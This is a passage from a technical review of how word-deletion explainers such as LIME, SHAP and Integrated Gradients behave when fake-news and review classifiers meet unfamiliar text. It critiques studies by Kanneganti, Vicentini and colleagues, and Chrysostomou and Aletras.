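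LIME and SHAP average over many deletions, so the result depends on how the classifier responds to increasing damage. If any damage at all raises the score by a fixed amount *b*, SHAP with a blank text as its starting point divides −*b* equally among the words, and LIME's constant term absorbs nearly all of it. Neither matters much for a long article. But suppose the score rises by *b* for every missing word. A copy with *k* words missing then gets

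$$f(\text{copy}) = m(\text{copy}) + b\,k$$

where *m* is the part of the score that comes from the remaining words' meaning. The second term is linear in the number of missing words, so SHAP adds exactly −*b* to every word's attribution, and so does LIME apart from its small penalty on large weights.

Even a tiny *b* can matter, because attributions in a long article can average less than 0.002. A *b* of 0.001 can then be more than half the size of a typical attribution, and neutral words would look like weak evidence for "real". If an article has no usable evidence, the scores of its copies could still drift away from 0.5, and an analyst could mistake the drift for evidence. If deleting "is" damages a sentence more than deleting "the", the ranking of the words also changes.

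### The argument in 2021

Complaints about damaged inputs were already common by 2021. In the best known, Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when a classifier does worse after words are removed, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the strange input is to blame. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument was too weak. They replied that for one particular trained classifier the cause is clear, because someone replaced the words and the output changed. They added that a classifier whose training included damaged text would be a different classifier.

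Hase and colleagues' own objection was that readers expect highlights to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and these explanations may not. They imagined a BERT model that labels single words as positive or negative, with an explainer that swaps each word for the placeholder. The training data never contained the placeholder, so the output for it depends largely on the model's random starting values and other training settings. Every attribution is then the difference between the output for a word and a more or less arbitrary number. They called such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

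They also compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with ten random seeds each, on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and SNLI (pairs of sentences, where the task is to judge whether one follows from the other). Then they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same words, so differences in accuracy should reflect how unnatural each method made the input.

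| Method | What the classifier receives | Accuracy on damaged text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | the full text, with the network blocked from using the removed words | one of the two best |
| Placeholder | a mask token in place of each removed word | one of the two best |
| Slice out | a shorter text with the gaps closed | up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | zeros in place of the numbers that represent each removed word | up to 10.5 points below the placeholder (BERT, SST-2) |
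| Marginalise | many versions with plausible substitutes, whose predictions are averaged | often more than 10 points below the best |

LIME usually deletes words, which was not the least disruptive way to remove them. The removal method mattered much less once the researchers added a copy of every training text with the same label but with random words removed. Accuracy on texts with words removed rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

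LIME's comprehensiveness scores also fell after this training, from 33.9 points to 22.1 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Hase and colleagues concluded that ordinary classifiers get inflated scores partly because strange inputs can easily push their confidence to 0 or 1. But the drop could have another cause. The damaged training copies kept their original labels, so the classifiers learned to keep their predictions when words are missing, which lowers comprehensiveness by itself. None of these tests used news articles or out-of-domain text.

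### How unusual damaged text is to a classifier

To measure this shift, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used a statistical test to compare RoBERTa's internal representations of masked and ordinary texts on 16 datasets. Masked texts passed the test consistently only if the model had trained on masked texts. When every word was masked, normally trained classifiers did worse than always picking the most common label. Masked fine-tuning, the proposed remedy, masks a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch. It did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text.

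*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) counts a text as unusual if the model assigns it a lower probability than it assigns to 99% of the original sentences. For a Gemma-2b model trained on SST-2, at most about 2% of sentences were unusual after words were erased or replaced with placeholders. For an instruction-following version that was prompted without further training, the figure was 93% to 99% with placeholders and 20% to 81% with words erased, depending on which explainer had chosen the words. When another language model filled the gaps with fluent text, the figure stayed below 11%.

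The low figure for the trained classifier is not very reassuring. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that training on a labelled task makes models less sensitive to changes of style, so the classifier may not detect that damaged text is unusual and still label it differently. The high figure matters for news because large prompted models can do much better than trained classifiers on unfamiliar articles, and deletion-based explanations could be least trustworthy for those models. So far, though, the evidence comes from one small 2024 model. The figures above are for film reviews. The study also used AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, but did not test a domain shift.

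In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately manipulated a removal score. They trained a detector to tell intact texts from damaged ones and used it to change a classifier's confidence only on the damaged ones. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, while predictions on intact reviews stayed the same. LIME scored 0.38 on the same classifier without the detector. An honest developer would not manipulate a classifier this way, but the result shows that a high removal score can be unrelated to how a classifier handles real articles.

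### Filling the gaps with new words

In *LIME-LLM* (January 2026), Mihaila, Polat and colleagues replaced random deletion with controlled rewriting. Their method selects some words to keep, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the gaps between them. Each selection produces one new text. Half of the 20 texts aim to preserve the predicted label and half aim to reverse it. For the second half, the prompt forbids synonyms, because language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" when the task calls for "great". The method then fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does.

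The researchers tested it on 50 texts each from SST-2, HateXplain (hate speech) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences), all of which a BERT classifier had labelled correctly. They measured how well the attributions ranked the words that human annotators had marked as important. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME-LLM | Gain over LIME | Integrated Gradients |
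|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.510 | 0.681 | 34% | 0.665 |
| HateXplain | 0.336 | 0.627 | 87% | 0.579 |
| CoLA | 0.255 | 0.598 | 135% | 0.540 |

The largest percentage gains come from the datasets where LIME did much worse than a random ranking. On CoLA, LIME-LLM is only modestly better than chance. More importantly, agreement with annotators measures how plausible an explanation looks to people, so an explainer that correctly highlighted "getty" would do badly on this test. LIME-LLM also tends to replace words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, so some of the agreement may come from the language model rather than the classifier.

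Mihaila and colleagues did not use news or out-of-domain text, and they leave longer documents as an open question. A health story rewritten fluently is still out of domain for a classifier trained on politics. The new wording can also introduce its own shift. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), synthetic text may contain hidden patterns that language models can exploit, which would make a faithfulness test misleading in a different way.

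### Training the classifier for missing words

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make preparation for damaged text part of the definition of a faithful explanation. In their definition, an attribution must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input. The alterations must also be "training-supported", meaning that the model trained on such altered inputs or that its training explicitly prepared it for them. They define the attribution of word *i* as

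$$\alpha_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $\ell$ is the model's raw score for an output and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word *i* replaced by something that stands for its absence. The first term is the model's ordinary output. The second is meaningful, they argue, only if the model has learned what a missing word is. Otherwise it is an extrapolation beyond the training data, and computing the difference more precisely doesn't help.

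Their own language model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition for input words because it is trained to reconstruct texts in which anything from none to all of the words are hidden. It comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. A team with an ordinary news classifier would have to train it further to meet the condition, but masked fine-tuning would take much less computing power than building a new language model.

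Hase and colleagues' reply to Hooker is also a good argument against applying the rule everywhere. The effect of deleting a word is a fact about the classifier, even if the resulting text is strange. An engineer can use it directly to learn how a filter handles garbled posts, but the stricter standard is needed when an editor wants to know why the filter labelled a normal article fake.

The rule is also harder to satisfy on unfamiliar news, because training a classifier on political articles with missing words may not prepare it for health stories with missing words. Neither the 2023 work on masked fine-tuning nor the Steerling paper reports testing whether this ability transfers to out-of-domain news.

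### Whether unfamiliar news makes it worse

Deleting words may distort attributions more on out-of-domain news. If such an article contains less evidence that a classifier can use, the part of each attribution that comes from meaning shrinks, but the part that comes from broken grammar may not. Suppose that in the vaccine headline the effect of "said" drops from 0.10 to 0.01 while the grammar effect stays at 0.15. Deleting "said" then changes the score by −0.16 and deleting "is" changes it by −0.15, so the words look about equally important even though only "said" carries any evidence. The opposite is also possible if a classifier's score is stuck near 1 on unfamiliar news, because deletions may then hardly change it.

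The closest measurement comes from Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022). In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, they trained BERT on each of six review datasets and tested each classifier, without retraining, on its own dataset and two others. When they removed words at random, without using an explainer, comprehensiveness was higher out-of-domain in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and the average rose from 0.18 to 0.22. When they kept only randomly chosen words, sufficiency was lower out-of-domain in 8 of the 12.

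These numbers are consistent with a worse second shift but don't establish one. The comprehensiveness score divides the fall in confidence by the fall when the whole text is blank. If a classifier starts out less confident on unfamiliar reviews, the score can rise even though random deletion lowers confidence no more than it does on familiar ones. Random deletion also removes evidence along with the grammar, so a larger effect could mean that the prediction depended on fewer words.

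For news, even this indirect evidence is missing. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (2022) covers news and fact-checked stories from later years, but it reports faithfulness as a multiple of the random baseline, which hides any change in the baseline. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would make the same random deletions in familiar and unfamiliar news and compare an ordinary classifier with one trained on masked text. If only the ordinary classifier became more erratic on the unfamiliar articles, the likely cause would be its response to text with missing words.

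## Reading explanations of individual news stories

Kanneganti (2023), in *A New cross-domain strategy based XAI models for fake news detection*, made the most direct attempt so far to see what local explainers produce as news becomes less like a classifier's training data. Kanneganti fine-tuned BERT to label short texts as real or fake at four levels of distance between training and test data, and at each level used LIME, Anchor, SHAP and eli5's TextExplainer to explain six to eight headlines and claims.

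The classifier reads at most 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), so these are explanations of headlines, not articles. Even some headlines are too long. One of Kanneganti's, about New York doctors and kidney injuries in covid-19 patients, gets cut off around "covid". LIME usually deletes words and closes the gaps, so deleting a word near the start can bring a word that was cut off into the classifier's input. The weight of "doctors" then partly measures the effect of adding that word.

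### Four levels of distance

| Level | Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Best pair in the results table | Best pair in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COVID-19 | COVID-19 | 0.84 | LIME and Anchor | all four did well |
| 2 | mixed news, including COVID-19 | COVID-19 | 0.68 | SHAP and eli5 | LIME and eli5 |
| 3 | COVID-19 | mixed news | 0.60 | LIME and eli5 | eli5 and Anchor |
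| 4 | mixed news without COVID-19 | COVID-19 | 0.57 | LIME and SHAP | LIME and SHAP |

Accuracy falls at every step and is close to guessing at level 4. The errors are also unevenly split between real and fake items. At level 3 the classifier recognised 95% of the real items but only 28% of the fake ones, whereas at level 4 it recognised only 30% of the real items and 83% of the fake ones.

The table follows the results part of the paper because the design part swaps levels 2 and 3. In the design part, the level-2 classifier is trained on COVID-19 texts alone and the level-3 classifier on the mixture. The headlines chosen for explanation fit the results version better. Under that version, the political headlines explained at level 2 come from a domain that was in the training data, so they are not out-of-domain. The out-of-domain cases are the political headlines at level 3 and the COVID-19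 headlines at level 4. Kanneganti also trained a new classifier for each level, so a change in the explanations between levels could come from either the classifier or the text.

The choice of best pairs is poorly supported. The results table and the conclusion agree fully only at level 4, and Kanneganti gives no numerical criterion for either list and reports no faithfulness measure, random baseline or test with readers. The conclusion praises LIME and SHAP at level 4 for "consistency in classifying the news accurately", but these methods explain classifications rather than make them. Recommending LIME together with eli5 is also odd, since eli5's TextExplainer is a version of LIME.

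The printed numbers are more useful than the verdicts. They include several predictions close to 0.5, with the word weights alongside.

### Headlines with scores near 0.5

At level 2, the classifier scored "real" and "fake" almost equally for two political headlines, but gave a short COVID-19 claim a more confident label. Negative LIME weights count towards "real" and positive ones towards "fake".

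| Headline | Label and probability under LIME | Largest LIME weights | Anchor rule and its precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump looms behind both Obama and Haley speeches | real, 0.58 | speeches −0.13, and −0.13, looms −0.07, Trump −0.03, both +0.01 | "speeches", 0.75 |
| Osama bin Laden older brother rents luxury student flats Scotland | fake, 0.53 | laden −0.09, luxury −0.07, flats +0.05, rents −0.05, Scotland +0.03 | six of the ten words, 0.96 |
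| Cocaine used covid protection | fake, 0.70 | used −0.06, cocaine −0.04, protection +0.02, covid +0.01 | none found, 1.00 |

The cocaine headline has the smallest weights, even though its score is the furthest from 0.5. We would expect this because the logistic function is steepest at 0.5. A score near 0.5 therefore does not mean that there is nothing to explain.

SHAP's figures help explain the two near ties. The example in SHAP's *text plot* tutorial feeds log-odds to the explainer, and Kanneganti's SHAP values must be on a similar scale, because many of them are above 1 or below 0. For both political headlines, the base value converts to a probability of about 0.85 for "fake". The words lower this to 0.32 for the Trump headline and 0.62 for the Bin Laden headline. They count heavily towards "real", but the scores end up in the middle because the base value favours "fake".

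This differs from a near tie caused by a lack of evidence or by words that conflict with each other. The listed words in the Trump headline hardly conflict, because four of the five point to "real" and the fifth has a weight of 0.01. An editor who saw only the label "fake, 0.53" and the highlights for the Bin Laden headline would probably assume that the highlighted words were the reason for the label, although most of them count against it.

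The cocaine headline starts from a similar lean, at 0.78, and ends at 0.93. LIME can represent this lean in the intercept, the constant term of its surrogate model, which it returns separately from the word weights. A display that shows only the words omits the intercept, so a fairly confident label can appear with four tiny weights.

Anchor returned an empty rule for this headline, and Kanneganti counted that as a failure. But according to Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Alibi, the library Kanneganti used to run Anchor, an empty rule is expected behaviour. It means the label very probably stays the same however the words change. The precision of 1.00 fits this reading. The empty rule may be the most useful explanation in the table, because it shows an editor that this classifier would label almost any version of the headline fake.

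Seldon also says rules can be long when a text is close to the decision boundary, which fits the six-word rule for the Bin Laden headline. The rule for the Trump headline is the single word "speeches", but its precision is 0.75, well below the usual target of 0.95. This means a quarter of the altered headlines that kept the word changed label.

The minus signs in the row for the cocaine headline are probably a mistake. By the paper's convention, they mean that "used" and "cocaine" count towards "real", but Kanneganti describes both words as contributing to "fake". The SHAP results support this description, since the words raise the score from 0.78 to 0.93.

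Two Level 3 headlines scored close to 0.5. Both are truly out-of-domain, because the classifier had trained only on COVID-19 texts. "Europeans future Putin migrant crisis video" scored 0.51 for "fake". LIME gave "video" a weight of −0.17 and "Putin" −0.15, against +0.07 for "Europeans" and +0.05 for "future". "Americans disconnected reality insouciant become euphemism" scored 0.53 for "real", and LIME gave "euphemism" −0.20 and "insouciant" +0.08. The two Level 3 headlines most confidently labelled "fake", at 0.70 and 0.71, have no listed weight above 0.03.

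For these two unfamiliar headlines, LIME gave sizeable weights with opposite signs. Kanneganti concluded that LIME was "unstable" on the European one, but opposite signs within one explanation don't show instability. Showing it would require repeated runs that gave different weights, and the paper reports none. Kanneganti also did not delete the negative words to check whether they were really lowering the score.

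Even if the weights are faithful, it is unclear what an editor could do with them. The classifier can hardly have learned from a collection of COVID-19 posts that "euphemism" is a sign of real news. The word may get −0.20 only because the network has to produce some number for it, in which case the explanation would correctly describe an arbitrary response.

### One headline, several predictions

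LIME, SHAP and Anchor all start by running the classifier on the original headline, so they have to report the same label when the classifier and text are the same. Kanneganti's tables often list different labels across the methods.

| Headline | Level | LIME | SHAP, converted | Anchor | eli5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine used covid protection | 1 | real, 0.61 | real, 0.76 | fake | real, 0.85 |
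| Covid Chinese health authorities confirm zero patients sex bats | 2 | fake, 0.78 | real, 0.80 | real | fake, 0.76 |
| Europeans future Putin migrant crisis video | 3 | fake, 0.51 | fake, 0.57 | fake | real, 0.87 |
| Osama bin Laden older brother rents luxury student flats Scotland | 4 | fake, 0.51 | fake, 0.50 | fake | real, 0.55 |

Anchor and LIME explain a classifier's predictions and make none of their own, so Kanneganti is wrong to treat such differences as differences in skill, as in the claim that Anchor "was able to predict the text as fake" for the cocaine headline where LIME got it wrong. The level-1 conflict must come from a different classifier or text, a mix-up of labels, or a copying error. A copying error is a real possibility because the Anchor entries for the cocaine and banana headlines are identical at levels 1 and 4. At level 2, two of SHAP's rows repeat eli5's numbers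 exactly. The SHAP value for the Chinese headline is −1.404 in the table and +1.40 in the discussion, which would reverse its label.

Eli5 is a special case because it almost certainly displayed the surrogate's prediction instead of BERT's. According to eli5's reference pages, the function that displays explanations uses the "locally-fit classification pipeline", which is the simple model fitted to the distorted copies. Consistent with this, eli5's probability in 27 of the 29 rows equals the logistic function of the score printed next to it, which is how logistic regression turns a score into a probability.

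This score is the surrogate's log-odds. Kanneganti describes it as an accuracy weighted by the similarity of each distorted copy to the original, but an accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, and the printed scores run from −7.6 to 8.7. eli5 does compute such an accuracy to check the surrogate, but the paper gives no figures for how well any surrogate fitted.

For the European headline, the surrogate assigned a probability of 87% to "real", while BERT gave a slightly higher probability to "fake" than to "real". A surrogate whose label differs from BERT's on the text it is supposed to explain is a poor guide to that text. The fit metrics might have exposed the problem, but the conclusion names eli5 as one of the two best explainers at this level.

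LIME's probabilities have a different problem. At level 4, none of them is above 0.73, even though SHAP's scores convert to as much as 0.99. The likeliest cause is a small programming mistake. BERT's raw outputs go through a function called softmax, which turns them into probabilities. Kanneganti's network already ends with softmax. If the code that passes the outputs to LIME applies it again, a probability *p* becomes

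$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2p-1)}}$$

which can't go below 0.27 or above 0.73. The table applies this formula to SHAP's scores for the level-4 headlines.

| Headline | Probability of "fake" from SHAP | After a second softmax | LIME's printed probability | Largest LIME weight, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities and bats | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.017 |
| Hot bath | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
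| Bananas | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.010 |
| Cocaine | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.004 |
| Bleach | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Experts on false negatives | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Trump | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Bin Laden | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

Six of the eight match to two decimals and the other two are off by 0.01, which would be an unlikely coincidence without a second softmax. The evidence is weaker at level 2. The formula turns SHAP's 0.93 for the cocaine headline into the 0.70 that LIME printed, and it comes within 0.01 for the Trump headline. But three other probabilities at that level are above 0.73, so a second softmax can't explain the whole table.

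On this reading, the cocaine headline's actual score was about 0.93 rather than 0.70, which would help explain its small weights. At 0.93, the slope of the logistic function is less than a third of its value for the two political headlines, so the same evidence changes the score much less.

The same thing happens on a larger scale at level 4. This is probably the most interesting result in the paper, though Kanneganti doesn't discuss it. The classifier had never trained on COVID-19 news, yet it gave five of the six COVID-19 headlines at least a 95% probability of being fake, and it was wrong about two of those five. The median listed LIME weight for the six headlines was 0.008, compared with 0.14 when the level-1 classifier, trained on COVID-19 texts, labelled the same headlines. A second softmax shrinks weights by a factor of 2 to 2.5, far too little to explain the difference.

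The two political headlines at level 4, which were the in-domain ones, had a median LIME weight of 0.075, and the classifier was almost exactly tied on one of them. In this small sample, the classifier labeled the out-of-domain headlines more confidently than the in-domain ones, but their LIME explanations had smaller weights, near zero.

SHAP explains the same predictions differently because it works in log-odds. The words of the banana headline add 3.5 to its score and those of the cocaine headline add 2.6, so SHAP's display would be full of colour where LIME's has almost none. Both displays may be right. The words push the classifier further towards "fake", but its probability of "fake" is already 0.80 to 0.87 with every word masked, so it can't rise much. An editor would learn more from that starting probability than from either set of highlights.

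The Bin Laden headline at level 4 shows the opposite case. The words lower its SHAP score from 0.83 to 0.50, a tie between the two classes. A two-class classifier is most uncertain at zero log-odds, yet Kanneganti interprets the final value, 0.007 in log-odds, as "minimal model uncertainty".

This evidence comes from a few hand-picked headlines in tables with many errors, so it can only suggest what to look for in a better experiment. It still includes examples of large attributions at scores near 0.5 and tiny attributions at high confidence.

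### Political words in two Brazilian collections

In *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) used Portuguese news texts instead of headlines, and many more of them. They fine-tuned BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, on two collections of real and fake news from Brazil, Fake.Br (covering 2016 to 2018) and FakeRecogna (covering 2019 to 2021). For each collection, they trained one classifier on the full text and another on text without numbers or stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").

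| Classifier | Training data | Stop words | Accuracy on its own test set | Loss on its own test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | FakeRecogna | kept | 0.995 | 0.019 |
| Model 2 | FakeRecogna | removed | 0.955 | 0.142 |
| Model 3 | Fake.Br | kept | 0.991 | 0.038 |
| Model 4 | Fake.Br | removed | 0.960 | 0.114 |

They selected up to 40 stories per classifier, 156 in all, and explained each prediction with both LIME and Integrated Gradients. They examined 32 of the resulting 312 explanations closely. They deliberately included stories that the classifiers had confidently misclassified, so the selection is harder than an ordinary day's news. But every story came from the same collection as the classifier's training data, so none was out-of-domain.

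The FakeRecogna classifiers mostly treated political words as evidence for real news, while LIME showed that the Fake.Br classifiers treated them as evidence for fake news. In one fake story that Model 1 labelled real, "Bolsonaro" and "presidente" counted towards "real". Vicentini and colleagues suggest that Brazil's change of government may explain the difference between the two collections.

Word counts from the two collections give some independent support for the reversal. Proper nouns are more common in real news in FakeRecogna and more common in fake news in Fake.Br, where names of people also make up a clearly larger share of the fake stories. The explainers were therefore probably picking up something the classifiers had learned from their data. The counts can't show that politics caused the reversal, because the collections also differ in topic and in how their makers gathered the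 stories. FakeRecogna, for instance, includes a lot of pandemic news.

An editor would benefit from knowing about a reversal like this before using the classifier on news from another period. If Model 1 labelled a political story from 2017 as real and LIME highlighted "presidente", the explanation could be faithful to the model even though the word was a bad reason for the label. This is an extrapolation, because nobody explained Model 1's labels on 2017 stories.

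Individual explanations were harder to interpret. For a real story that Model 1 labelled correctly, LIME weighted "Lupa", the name of a fact-checking agency, towards "real", while Integrated Gradients weighted it towards "fake". Vicentini and colleagues interpret the weight towards "real" as a sign of credibility and the weight towards "fake" as possible inconsistency in how the model treats fact-checking. Both interpretations sound reasonable, but a person reading highlights by eye can usually find a plausible explanation for either direction.

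Integrated Gradients scores pieces of words, and the researchers gave each word the highest score among its pieces instead of the sum, which makes comparison of the two methods less reliable. For example, a word with pieces scoring −0.3 and +0.1 gets +0.1 instead of −0.2. This rule would tend to make long words look more like evidence for "real" than they are. It can't explain the negative score for "Lupa", since the highest score is negative only if every piece has a negative score.

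Vicentini and colleagues found LIME easier to interpret than Integrated Gradients, mainly because it highlighted far fewer words. Integrated Gradients coloured nearly the whole text, mostly in shades of purple that represented a balance between real and fake. The researchers were judging displays they had made themselves, and ease of interpretation doesn't show which method was more faithful. To test faithfulness, they also removed words.

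### Removing up to five words

They deleted the most important word from each selected story, then the top two, and so on up to five, and recorded the average confidence each time. With LIME's ranking, Model 3's confidence fell only from 0.968 to 0.960 after all five deletions, and Models 2 and 4 were also fairly stable. With the Integrated Gradients ranking, Models 1, 3 and 4 mostly stayed above 0.92, and Model 2 fell from 0.93 to about 0.90.

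Model 1 under LIME was the exception. Its confidence rose slightly at first and was still 0.972 after three deletions, but it fell to 0.497 after the fourth and stayed below 0.5. "Confidence" here must mean the probability of one fixed label, since it falls below 0.5. Vicentini and colleagues conclude that LIME's explanations are more reliable for this classifier.

Such a sudden fall is suspicious. Each story has its own list of top words, so some stories should flip after one deletion and others after three or five, and the average should decline gradually. The average over 37 stories could fall by 0.475 when the fourth word is deleted if about half of them switched from near certainty in one label to near certainty in the other, or if all of them lost about half their confidence. Neither is impossible, but an error in the code at that step could produce the same drop.

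Damaged grammar is another possible explanation. In the example of Model 1's mistake, LIME's top words include "A", "O" and "de", the Portuguese for "the" and "of". Vicentini and colleagues report elsewhere that just changing whether the test texts contain stop words lowered the accuracy of Models 1, 3 and 4 to about 50%. If LIME's top four words are often articles and prepositions, deleting them could have a similar effect. But Model 3 hardly reacted to LIME's deletions even though it is just as sensitive to missing stop words, so this can't be the whole explanation.

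For the classifiers whose results barely changed, Vicentini and colleagues conclude that the model uses the text as a whole. The same flat lines would appear if the explainers had picked unimportant words. The study did not test the removal of five random words from the same stories, which would have helped to distinguish between these two possibilities, at least for Model 1.

*Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) provides a rough in-domain comparison. They trained two older kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a CNN, on ISOT and blanked out words in the order given by SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. The number of words it took to reverse the label depended far more on the network than on the explainer, averaging 9.5 to 9.9 for the LSTM and 4.8 to 5.0 for the CNN.

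A limit of five words would therefore miss many of the LSTM's reversals. But ISOT articles average 415 words, while the Brazilian stories average roughly 92 for fake news and 120 for real news. Five words are a larger share of the Brazilian stories, yet deleting them barely changed most of those classifiers' outputs. Siwek and colleagues had no random baseline either, and they warn that blanking out words can create unnatural inputs, especially for the LSTM. Deleting the top few words can have little effect even on familiar news, so a small effect alone doesn't show that domain shift has spoiled the explanation.

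### What the test on the other collection measured

Vicentini and colleagues then ran each classifier on the collection it had not been trained on. Every model lost at least 16% of its performance, and Model 2 declined the least. Model 4 fell from 96% accuracy to 52%, and both Fake.Br classifiers were close to 50% under most of the changes tested. This was the right setting for testing explanations because the classifiers stayed fixed and the news was clearly out-of-domain.

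However, the test measured only accuracy and loss. It did not include LIME or Integrated Gradients explanations for any story from the other collection. The paper's claim that the classifiers' sensitivity to out-of-domain text affects how explainers behave is plausible, but it is inferred from the fall in accuracy, and an explainer could remain perfectly faithful to a classifier even if the classifier were guessing.

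The loss contains some information about confidence, which matters for what the missing explanations would have looked like. Assuming it is the usual cross-entropy, each story contributes −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A confident mistake is therefore very expensive. For a classifier with accuracy *a* that reports the same confidence *c* on every story, the average loss is

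$$-a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

With half the labels correct, this gives the following values.

| Confidence on every story | Loss at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 0.97 | 1.77 |

Vicentini and colleagues describe Model 1's loss as increasing sharply on the other collection, but a sharp increase doesn't show that the model was confident in its wrong labels. Its loss on familiar stories was 0.019, so even a classifier that gave 0.5 to every story, for a loss of about 0.69, would show a 36-fold increase. If the loss on the other collection was well above 0.69, many of the wrong labels must have been confident, and their highlights could have looked as decisive as those on familiar news.

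## Word-removal tests across subject domains

Chrysostomou and Aletras ran the test that the Brazilian study left out. They explained each classifier's predictions on familiar and unfamiliar reviews, then removed either the words that the explainers ranked highest or random words. Both sets of words often scored higher on the unfamiliar reviews than on the familiar ones. They did not test news articles, LIME or SHAP.

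### How the two scores work

Let *x* be the full text, *ŷ* the label the classifier gives it, and *R* the words an explainer ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when those words are removed, and sufficiency measures how little confidence falls when only those words are kept:

$$\mathrm{Comp} = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\setminus R})\bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{Suff} = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid R)\bigr)$$

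Higher is better for both. A classifier can lose much more confidence on some texts than on others, so Chrysostomou and Aletras also divide by the fall in confidence on an empty input, which here is a sequence of zeros. Call that fall *D*:

$$D = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid \text{empty})\bigr)$$

Their formulas for the normalised scores then simplify to

$$\mathrm{NormComp} = \frac{\mathrm{Comp}}{D}, \qquad \mathrm{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{1 - \mathrm{Suff}}{D}$$

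Suppose a classifier gives an article a 0.90 probability of being fake and gives an empty input 0.50, so *D* is 0.40. If removing the top words lowers the probability to 0.60, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the top words alone give a probability of 0.85, normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.05/0.40, or about 0.88.

Each reported score is an average over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, because the result depends on how many words count as "top". The published averages seem to include a fifth term of zero, for removing or keeping nothing. In one test, the scores at the first three lengths are 0.39, 0.69 and 0.80, and the average is 0.54. If that were an average of four terms, the score at 50% would be only 0.28. With the extra zero, it would be a believable 0.82. The extra zero lowers every average by a fifth and does not affect comparisons between them.

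### Higher scores on unfamiliar reviews

The six datasets form two groups. SST (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews) and Yelp (mostly restaurant reviews) have two labels, positive and negative. The other three contain Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, and have a third label, neutral. Testing each BERT classifier on all three datasets in its group gives six in-domain tests and twelve out-of-domain ones.

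They compared five attribution methods with a random baseline, which ranks the words in random order. Attention uses the weights with which BERT combines information from different words, and scaled attention multiplies those weights by their gradients. Input-times-gradient multiplies each word's numerical representation by its gradient. DeepLift compares the neurons' activity with their activity on an empty input. The fifth method is Integrated Gradients.

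The classifier trained on Yelp is a good example of the problem. The table gives its normalised comprehensiveness.

| Test reviews | F1 | Random | DeepLift | DeepLift ÷ random | Scaled attention | Scaled attention ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (in-domain) | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| SST | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.24 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| IMDB | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 1.21 | 0.34 | 1.79 |

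DeepLift's score rises on both unfamiliar datasets, but the ratio of its score to the score for random words falls slightly. DeepLift's advantage over random words is 0.04 in every case. The published scores have only two decimals, so rounding alone could account for the fall in the ratio.

The pattern is clearer across all the tests. These are unweighted averages of the published comprehensiveness scores.

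| Method | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Ratio to random, in-domain | Ratio to random, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled attention | 0.39 | 0.45 | 2.20 | 2.05 |
| Attention | 0.23 | 0.28 | 1.30 | 1.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| DeepLift | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 1.05 |

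All five methods score higher on comprehensiveness out-of-domain but do slightly worse relative to random words. Comprehensiveness rises in 41 of the 60 out-of-domain comparisons, while sufficiency rises in only 21.

Chrysostomou and Aletras call the increases misleading. They recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it beats the random baseline, and they treat a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness. DeepLift fails this test on all six out-of-domain pairs of Amazon reviews. It also fails on two of the three Amazon datasets in-domain, so domain shift can't fully explain its failures.

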